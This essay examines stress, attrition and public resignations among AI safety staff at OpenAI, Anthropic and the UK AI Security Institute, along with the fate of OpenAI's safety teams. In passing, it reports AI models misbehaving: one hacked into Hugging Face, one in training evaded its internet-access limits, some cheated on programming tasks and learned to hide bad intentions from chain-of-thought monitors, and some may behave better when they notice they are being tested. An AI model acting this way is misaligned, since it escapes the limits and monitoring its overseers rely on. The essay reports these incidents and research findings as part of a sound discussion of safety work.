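"Several" could be a large or small share of the people doing this work. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. If five people took leave or had counseling, that would be at most one in 20 of the technical staff. A few people in any workforce this size will need such help in an ordinary year, so the number alone is not alarming. The stronger evidence is that four people linked these cases to the work, though they were presumably describing colleagues' health from the outside, and people seldom break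 down for only one reason.

The institute's testers have little control over their timetable, because a test is most useful if it is finished before the model's release, and the company sets the release date. The testers learn what the new model can do in those same few weeks, so deadline pressure and frightening results tend to come together. This makes it hard even for the testers to tell which is causing the stress.

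*Reflections on AISI*, by a research director who had come from DeepMind, gives a much warmer account from inside the institute. It describes the job as the director's favorite to date and says the director had never worked in an organization so full of people who took AI seriously. The director was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. A director's experience may differ from that of someone running tests against a deadline, so this account does not contradict the Financial Times. It does show that people can leave a stressful workplace for unrelated reasons.

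### Greenberg's survey of people working on global problems

The most detailed figures on strain come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, which offers psychological tools for self-improvement. His team asked people who work on large global problems whether and how they found the work psychologically difficult, and what had helped. He presented the results in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing such problems.

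AI was only one of the problems the respondents worked on. Their fields were threats to human survival, animal welfare and factory farming, and building effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. The number of people who answered each question varied from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway.

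The median respondent chose six psychological challenges from a list. The most common was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), some experience of burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry about work (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), difficulties with other people (28%) or fear of death (22%). Just over half (52%) said that such challenges made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

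Very few respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, found this surprising because so many of them had thought of leaving, and wondered whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that generalized anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder are specific patterns, and that people can struggle a good deal without fitting either.

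The results don't establish that people in AI answered much like everyone else, though some readers have assumed so and treated these percentages as figures for AI safety workers. The 59% can include people upset by conditions on factory farms as well as people who test AI models. Even for the whole sample, chance alone gives each headline percentage a margin of error of about nine to 13 points either way. If a third of 90 respondents worked on AI, there would be only 30 of them, and the margin on a figure such as 45% would grow to about 18 points. The group employed at AI labs would be smaller still.

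The missing answers could distort the result more than chance could. Suppose that 110 people began the survey and 60 answered the question about leaving, so that 45% is 27 people. If none of the other 50 had ever considered leaving or cutting back, the true share among those who began would be 25%, and if all of them had, it would be 70%. The real figure is probably far from both extremes, but the answers might still be unrepresentative. A survey about psychological difficulties appeals most to people who have them. But anyone the work had already driven out of the field would not have been in the group, and a researcher in the middle of a 90-hour week is unlikely to fill in an optional questionnaire.

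The wording may also make some results look more severe than they are. People report more problems when they choose from a list than when they have to name them unprompted. Greenberg himself noted that burnout means different things to different people, from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. The 59% could include both a respondent who had one bad month in 2023 and one who can barely work today.

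### Fear of AI or ordinary pressure

People who accept that the strain is real disagree about its cause, and some attribute it to the subject itself. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes the OpenAI employee Hieu Pham, who wrote in February 2026, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Rodriguez, drawing on conversations with a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which people monitor the news compulsively and feel they can't stop working because so little time remains. Greenberg expects this to be especially common among people working on a problem that seems huge, changes constantly and feels like a moral responsibility.

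Others see the usual troubles of ambitious young professionals, such as long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. They suspect that people in the field prefer the grander explanation because it makes their distress a sign that their work is important. Greenberg gave this view some support when he described communities where people compete to work themselves hardest. Rodriguez said she mainly wants to do good, but is reluctant to rest partly because she wants others, including her manager, to see her as a hard worker.

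The ranking of complaints in the survey is weak evidence for the ordinary explanation. Trouble switching off and imposter syndrome are common in many demanding jobs, while fear of death, the complaint most closely tied to a catastrophe, was the least common of the nine. But someone who lies awake thinking about human extinction would also report trouble switching off.

A stronger test would compare these respondents with people in similar jobs that don't involve thinking about catastrophe. Early-career academics are an obvious choice, and several surveys have asked about their mental health. The journal Nature surveyed 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and later 7,600 postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate. Smaller studies covered 302 PhD students in Australia and 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin, and a meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier studies of PhD students.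 At first sight, the numbers look similar.

| Complaint | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics | Why the figures differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns (Nature, PhD students) | A person can rank a mild problem in the top five |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% had them frequently (Australia) | Greenberg's figure may include occasional feelings |
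| Anxiety | 54% had anxiety or worry about work | 17% had clinically significant symptoms (meta-analysis) | Worry is much more common than a disorder |
| Low mood | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% had clinically significant depression (meta-analysis) | Hopelessness need not be clinical depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely (Berlin) | The Berlin study took place during the pandemic and counted only severe cases |
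| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health (Nature, postdocs) | Cutting back is a smaller step than leaving |

Most of these rows compare different things. Even within academia, the share of people with symptoms of anxiety ranges from 17% in the meta-analysis to 39% among the postdocs Nature surveyed. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between academics and Greenberg's respondents. The table therefore doesn't show that working on global problems raises the rate of anxiety by 37 percentage points compared with doing a PhD.

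Two comparisons are somewhat fairer. The first is between the questions about leaving, which both covered people who had considered it because of the psychological effects of their work. Greenberg's figure was lower even though his question also included cutting back, but with so few respondents the difference could be due to chance. The second is between rates of clinical disorders. In the meta-analysis, 17% of PhD students had significant anxiety and 24% had significant depression, whereas Greenberg found very few people with either disorder. On these measures his respondents were no worse off than academics and may have been better off, which is some evidence against the idea that thinking about catastrophe is exceptionally harmful. Part of the gap may arise because people with a serious illness are less likely to be in work or to finish a survey.

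Those who attribute the strain to fear of AI can reply that academia is notorious for low pay, too few permanent posts for its qualified candidates, and little job security, while AI safety is well funded by comparison. They can argue that if AI safety workers still report about as much strain, something else must be adding to it, and fear of AI is a natural candidate.

Many AI safety workers don't have secure jobs. By one estimate, organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, which is probably an undercount. People who run training programs expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. If the average fellowship lasts three months, these equal 500 to 600 full-time positions, or roughly a third of the two groups' combined work. MATS, one of the best-known programs,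 has recently accepted only 4% to 7% of applicants. Of 18 fellows it followed after their funding extensions ended, three were unemployed five months later. People in this position live much like postdocs, but they have to reapply every few months rather than every few years.

Lab employees earn much more than most academics, and rival labs compete to hire them. Insecure funding could explain much of the strain among Greenberg's respondents but hardly any at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the ordinary pressures are more likely to be launch deadlines and performance reviews. The comparison with academia is therefore least informative about employees of these labs, whose departures attract press coverage.

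The two explanations also overlap. A researcher who believes that humanity has only a few years to make AI safe has a strong reason to work on Saturdays, so fear may harm researchers by leading them to work long hours. The same belief often draws people into the field and keeps them there. Rodriguez recalled a kind of high when she first became convinced of these risks, because she had found an important problem that few people took seriously. A lab could shorten the hours, but it could not remove all the anxiety that comes with this belief without also removing much of the motivation.

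### Strain among safety staff at the labs

Long hours at the labs probably affect some safety jobs much more than others. People who test a model or write its system card have to finish before the launch, so they work the same sprints as the engineers who build it. OpenAI's hurried testers and David Robinson, who complained about the company's constant sprints, were both in this group. Researchers on long-term alignment problems have fewer fixed deadlines and may be strained more by fear or their own ambition. If so, sprints are hardest on the staff a lab can replace most easily, and shortening them would not relieve the strain on those whose loss would do the most harm.

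How many people think about leaving is a poor guide to how many will leave. The career-profile data imply that labs lose between 7% and 21% of their staff in a year. If lab staff resembled Greenberg's respondents, 45% of whom had at some point considered leaving or cutting back, most of those who had considered it would still be in their jobs a year later. Some would have cut back instead, perhaps by turning down the hardest projects, and departure counts would not include them.

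Strain among those who stay could reduce a safety team's output as much as resignations do. Greenberg's respondents did not put a number on "moderately less effective". If it means losing a tenth of one's output, a team in which 52% of people are affected loses about 5% of its work; if it means a quarter, the team loses 13%. A team that loses 11% of its members in a year and takes six months to fill each vacancy loses about 5.5% of its working time. These figures are only illustrations and leave out the knowledge that departing colleagues take with them, but they suggest that a lab tracking only its attrition rate could miss half of the lost work.

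A lab could learn much more by giving its safety staff and its other researchers the same short questionnaire, once during a sprint and again a month after the release. Stress from deadlines should fade in both groups once the model is out. Fear of what the model can do would probably persist. If studying the dangers causes this fear, safety staff should report more of it than other researchers who work the same hours.

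## What people say when they resign in public

Resignation letters and essays sometimes explain why a particular person left, which career profiles and surveys can't do. Six public resignations have drawn most of the attention. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, and David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn. One of the six trained models and another was an economist, though press coverage tends to treat them all as part of a single exodus of safety staff. Their reasons also differ more than the headlines suggest.

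### Kokotajlo and Leike

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting how fast AI would progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once it came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told Fortune that he thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails", and that its communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what researchers could publish. He also suspected that other departing safety researchers agreed with him, though he could not speak for all of them. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

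Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 after about three years at the company (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that his long-running disagreements with the company's leaders about its core priorities had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should have put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes short of computing power. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

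Leike's choice of employer shows he still thought alignment research was worth doing inside an AI lab, so his objection was to how OpenAI treated it. Of the six, he drew the most direct link between his resignation and obstacles to safety work. Kokotajlo's complaint was more about how OpenAI would use its power in the future, which is harder to check.

### Sharma and Hitzig

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were "loud quitting" in the second week of February 2026. It identified a pattern of people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethical concerns. That description only partly fits the two who explained their resignations at length.

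Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. Some reports called him head of safety for the whole company, but Anthropic said he did not hold that role. In a little over two years there, he had studied why models flatter their users and worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His two-page, footnoted letter included the widely quoted sentence "The world is in peril." Gizmodo pointed out that he was referring to "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI and bioweapons. He cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism" to explain what he meant.

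He was much vaguer about Anthropic itself. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, at the company and in society, but he gave no example of a decision he thought was wrong. He also felt he had achieved what he came to do, and he planned to return to Britain, write, and perhaps study poetry. Someone with those plans might have left even a lab whose priorities he fully shared, so the letter is weak evidence of a problem at Anthropic.

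Hitzig, by contrast, objected specifically to OpenAI's decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT. An economist and poet, she had spent two years at the company working on how it built and priced its models and on its early safety policies. She resigned on the day the tests began and explained why in an essay for the New York Times.

Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and she expected the first ones to follow the rules. But she feared that the company would weaken those rules as it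 came to depend on the revenue, just as she believed Facebook had weakened its privacy promises. Her alternatives included independent oversight of how OpenAI used personal data, and using fees from businesses to fund free access.

Her essay makes the most testable prediction of the six, because in a few years anyone can compare OpenAI's advertising rules with the ones it started with. But the essay is about commercial incentives and manipulation, and has little bearing on whether OpenAI tests its models properly for catastrophic risks. She already held a research fellowship at Harvard, so she had academic work to go to.

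### Coxon

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 reached far more people than any of the others. His post on X had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both gambling with everyone's lives.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities, rather than on safety. He had done this for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months or so at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower. The word usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon was mainly repeating in public what many of his colleagues already believed.

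He specifically feared recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted his prediction of superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported him saying that staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake for civilization, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether and thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

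Some people suspected Coxon's motives. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, noted that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and that Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert considered this normal opportunistic publicity and believed Coxon was sincere. The planning helps explain why so many people heard the warning, but it doesn't affect whether the warning was correct.

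Four months is a short time to judge a company, so Coxon's account of Anthropic would be weak evidence by itself. But two senior Anthropic researchers publicly confirmed important parts of it.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson published the most developed argument, in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, called him a safety lead, and The News International called him a safety leader. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described his job more precisely as leading transparency work on the safety team. That work included the system cards, but he did not run the whole safety department. As one of OpenAI's longest-serving staff, he had seen more of its launches from the inside than most of his colleagues.

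Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards when they appear. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, because it relies on them to show what needs fixing, and that the failures get worse as systems become more capable. A weak model that escapes its restrictions is a nuisance, but a strong one might act like a ransomware gang that never sleeps and locks hospitals out of their computers.

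Robinson's main example was an incident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model hacked into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI then tightened its security, but the controls failed again. According to 爱范儿, a model in training got around its limits on internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson saw such failures as a pattern across the industry, and Anthropic has admitted that a configuration error switched off some of its own protections.

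Robinson then quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano saw a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson reasoned that if this is right, a lab may get no chance to learn from its worst mistake. He concluded that "the time for trial and error is over" and that labs have to get things nearly right the first time.

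The argument depends on how fast the damage from each failure grows compared with how fast the lab learns to prevent failures. If lessons from each generation of models halve the chance of a serious failure in the next, but such a failure would do three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half with each generation even though failures become rarer. If the damage per failure grew by only half, the expected damage would fall by a quarter each generation, and trial and error would be working. Robinson's examples show that failures continued after the first fix. They can't establish how fast the damage grows, but that rate hardly matters if a failure is irreversible.

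Robinson wanted labs to adopt the slow, careful planning of power stations and busy airports, as well as the nuclear industry's layers of backup. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on safety in aviation or nuclear power, or managed risk in the financial system. He also called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models. Researchers still lack a full definition of alignment, and models may be clever enough to notice when they are being tested and behave better than usual. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough, because Silicon Valley owes its success to extreme confidence, but dangerous technology calls for humility.

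The comparison with nuclear power and aviation has weaknesses. Both industries also learned from failure, becoming safer partly by investigating accidents. Layers of protection work best when they fail independently. If each of three barriers fails once in a hundred times and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million times. A capable model searching for a way out may find a weakness that all three share, which makes a joint failure more likely. Defenders of iterative deployment would add that laboratory tests miss problems that appear in ordinary use, so many small releases may be safer than a few large ones. In demanding a new science, Robinson partly concedes that labs can't simply borrow methods from industries that understand their machines better.

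OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson told Reuters (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to Constantin.

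The company's recent conduct partly supports the spokesperson's reply. It had shelved Astra and, The News International reported, stopped training its most advanced models. But holding back a launch would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model responsible had not been released. Pausing training could help with that kind of failure if the company did it before an incident. The spokesperson also did not answer Robinson's point about culture by listing improvements, since Robinson expected a company that works this way to keep adding safeguards after each failure.

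Robinson is a good witness on how much time and care went into the safety reports, because he worked on them. His views on how OpenAI secures its training systems, and on how near a catastrophe is, rely more on published incidents and other people's forecasts.

### The reasons they gave

| Person | Job | Time at the lab | Main stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | About 2 years | Distrust of the company | AI forecasting |
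| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI | About 3 years | Distrust of the company's priorities | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Leader of a safeguards research team, Anthropic | Over 2 years | Other work, and worry about the state of the world | Writing and poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | Economist and researcher, OpenAI | 2 years | A product decision (advertising) | Research fellowship at Harvard |
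| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | About 4 months, after OpenAI | Fear of the technology | Left the industry |
| David Robinson | Head of safety transparency, OpenAI | 3½ years | Distrust of the company's culture | Essay and interviews calling for stricter safeguards |

Three of the six, all from OpenAI, gave distrust of their employer as their main reason, making it the most common one. The reasons overlap. Coxon feared the technology and also distrusted both companies, and Kokotajlo's distrust mattered so much to him because he thought AGI was near.

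None of the six cited working hours, workload or ill health as a reason for leaving. Robinson came closest when he complained about constant sprints, but he was objecting to haste, not to his own exhaustion. Leike complained of too little computing power rather than too much work.

Long hours may still be a common reason for leaving. Even if 39% of all leavers blamed their hours, a random sample of six would include none of them about one time in 20. These six are not a random sample either, because newspapers have little reason to report that a researcher is tired, and the researcher may not want the next employer to read it. When reporters ask about hours, as the BBC did, they find people such as Amin Shali. Lilian Weng cited her health when she left Thinking Machines Lab. Resignation letters are much better evidence that some people leave over their employer's priorities than that few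 leave because of the workload.

### Leavers who say nothing

Most people who leave a lab never explain why in public. If Anthropic had about 2,100 employees in September 2025 and lost between 7% and 11% of them over the following year, as the career-profile data imply, then about 150 to 230 people left. The true number is probably higher, because some people, like Coxon, join and leave within the same year. Sharma, Coxon and Joe Benton published explanations that drew attention. Even if ten others published explanations that few people noticed, more than nine in ten of those who left gave no public explanation.

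Staff may leave silently for many reasons. Someone who moves to a rival for more money has little to announce. Others may be unhappy but bound by contract. Kokotajlo could speak freely only because he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, though he believed at the time that refusing could cost his family most of its wealth. Confidentiality rules also prevent people from giving the details that would make a complaint convincing, which may be why some statements are so general.

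Fear could silence current staff too. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, while the company cited a "breach of trust". In an open letter, the three disputed their dismissals and warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If the researchers are right, a period with few public complaints could mean that staff are either content or afraid.

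Money also affects who speaks. Replying to the commenters suspicious of Robinson's stock, another reader quoted by 爱范儿 wrote that people without money in America don't dare to tell the truth, and that being able to afford honesty doesn't make someone a liar. If that reader is right, public statements will come disproportionately from long-serving or early employees, who know the company well but whose experience may differ from that of recent recruits. Coxon is an exception, since he gave up his Anthropic equity.

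A polite farewell is not reliable either, because it can reveal very little about a dispute inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, announced his departure within hours of Leike's and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He had voted to dismiss the company's chief executive six months earlier, and a month after the announcement he founded a competing lab devoted to safe superintelligence.

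### The case for staying

Many employees share these fears and keep their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post, "Jacob is correct here." Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this passage more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

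Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He says researchers can nudge AI systems toward better behavior but have no reliable way to align them. Such statements are in one respect more persuasive than those of people who resign, because Hubinger and Marks had no resignation to justify and risked annoying their employer weeks before its planned share sale. But their views on the size of the danger are not independent of where they work. Lambert thinks that people at the labs, and at Anthropic especially, work with a religious energy that distorts their forecasts. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the possibility of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

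Hubinger and Coxon shared the fear, so it can't by itself explain why Coxon left. The difference between their jobs explains it better. Coxon made models more capable, so by his own reasoning every month of his work brought the danger closer. Hubinger works on the problem he says nobody has solved, and he may reasonably think leaving would make a solution less likely.

Safety researchers gave Benton the usual argument for staying, that their replacements would be less conscientious. Nolan reported Marks's view that labs keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The claims about researchers and about labs need separate evidence, because a safety researcher could be very hard to replace at a company that should nevertheless slow down.

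The argument from replacement can also justify too much. Coxon could have reasoned that Anthropic would soon find another pretraining researcher, so his leaving would change nothing. If every employee reasoned this way, nobody would leave, even though a mass departure would slow the lab a great deal. He seems to have had this problem in mind when he urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described his post as a call for other staff to rethink their work.

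Another reason for staying is the hope that stronger AI will help make later AI safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this idea days before Coxon resigned, though he also called a race toward self-improving systems risky and favored voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. People who share this hope have reason to remain at a leading lab, where they can use the strongest models. The plan's weakness is that the lab must be able to trust the AI's safety research before it knows how to make AI trustworthy.

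Employees who disagree with their company can also press for change from inside. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and pressing for change "voice", and warned that exit can take away the members who would have complained most effectively. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Lambert believes a substantial group of lab employees hold views like Coxon's, though he isn't sure they are a majority. A public resignation can reach more people than an internal memo, but people planning one can't count on 150 million views. Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and he thought Coxon had no idea how far his own would spread.

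Safety researchers who stay can make a lab look more responsible than it is and help it recruit, and an employee with unvested shares has a financial reason to find the case for staying convincing. Raising concerns internally only works if managers listen. Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before he resigned and joined a competitor that he hoped would listen more.

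## OpenAI's safety teams before and after their leaders left

OpenAI has the longest public record of what happens to safety work after its leaders leave, which people who resign rarely see for themselves. Since late 2020, leaders of its safety work have left one after another, and the company has closed three safety teams, or four if Preparedness counts as closed. Some projects continued for years after the people who started them left, while one team closed when its leader was still at the company.

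### The founders of Anthropic, 2020–21

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. The next year he founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, left in January 2021 to start a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

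Two of the projects they left behind fared very differently. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano and Amodei had published the method in 2017 with co-authors including Jan Leike, then at DeepMind. OpenAI hired Leike in early 2021 to lead its alignment work. A year later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT.

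The other project was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Chris Olah, who had led it, took his research program to Anthropic. OpenAI published more of this work in early 2021 but had no other prominent result until May 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in the much older GPT-2.

Human feedback improved OpenAI's products, which gave the company a commercial reason to replace the people who had left. Interpretability had no such use at the time. Human feedback was also easier to hand over, because its inventors had published a procedure and one of them was available to hire. Both explanations fit the facts, and both may be right.

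### The board crisis and the exits that followed

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, lost their board seats. Altman had earlier criticized Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company, according to Fortune (2024).

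No safety project stopped that week, and hardly anyone left the company. But only the board could overrule Altman on a risky release. Employees had just defeated it by threatening to resign, and a later board would have to expect the same response.

Many of the executives involved left over the following year. Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Leike left in May 2024, followed by John Schulman, a co-founder, in August and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, took a long leave and returned. The reasons for leaving differed, so the crisis can't explain every departure, but Daniel Kokotajlo said that for him the removal of the three directors "sealed the deal".

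### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis, with Sutskever and Leike in charge. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured.

This promise referred to a fixed amount of computing power, so even if OpenAI kept its word, the team's share would shrink as the company bought more. If the company's total tripled every year, the share would fall from 20% to about 7% after one year and 2% after two. According to Fortune's sources, the team never received what OpenAI had promised.

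OpenAI dismissed two members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures the following month. Wired reported within days that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Leike publicly criticized the company after that report, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. Schulman took over research on the risks of more powerful models but joined Leike at Anthropic less than three months later.

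The four-year program and the promise of computing power ended with the team, but Kokotajlo said several of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee to advise its board, but the committee reviews decisions and can't replace a group that runs experiments.

### Kokotajlo's count

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than as an organized walkout.

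This estimate comes from one former employee, who based it on his two years at the company and on friends who still worked there. He had left in April and was a critic of OpenAI. He chose to count only long-term safety specialists, leaving out the larger number of people working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, so the loss is nearly half of the specialists but a much smaller share of all safety staff.

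The count is still fairly reliable. Goldman named ten of the 14 people who left, including Schulman, Sutskever and Leike. Career profiles imply that OpenAI loses 18% of its recruits a year, and at that rate a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Even if Kokotajlo had missed ten people who stayed, the group would have shrunk by more than a third.

OpenAI didn't dispute the figures. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The spokesperson didn't say whether 16 people were enough, or who had taken over the work of the other 14.

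### What became of weak-to-strong research

The Superalignment team's best-known paper was *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and 11 colleagues. They wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI system that understood its task better than they did. No such system was available to study, so they used a small model to represent the people and a large one to represent the future system.

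First they trained the small model on a task, such as answering questions about a text, and had it label new examples. It made many mistakes. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels and tested whether it copied the mistakes or did better than its teacher. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

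gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (perfectly supervised model − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 84%, and the same student model trained on correct answers would get 90%, the student has recovered 24 points of the 30-point gap, or 80%. Burns and colleagues got close to that figure on language tasks, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, after adding a training term that favored the student's own confident answers over its teacher's. But simple training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. That task was the most like real alignment work, so the paper left the problem open.

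Seven of the paper's 12 authors left OpenAI within nine months of its publication. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov by April 2024, and Sutskever, Leike, Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had all gone by August.

OpenAI's output didn't drop immediately. In July 2024 it published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Three of the paper's six authors, including lead author Kirchner, had left by the time Goldman's article appeared the next month. A paper can come out months after its authors finish the experiments, so a count of publications in the year after an exodus will understate the damage.

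The work from 2025 is a better guide. Bowen Baker, one of the 12, stayed at OpenAI and led *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). His team used an older model, GPT-4o, to check a stronger model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught far more cheating this way than when it looked only at the stronger model's actions. Here too, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, but it monitors the stronger model instead of training it. The team also found a serious drawback. If developers penalize a model for the bad intentions it writes down, it can learn to cheat without writing them down.

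Two other authors also stayed at the company, Leo Gao to work on interpretability and Manas Joglekar on training models to confess when they have broken their instructions. OpenAI kept studying written reasoning too. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

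Research on the original question moved to Anthropic. Burns and Leike co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which trained models on labels the models had generated themselves, without outside supervision. On several tasks, these models performed as well as models trained on correct labels.

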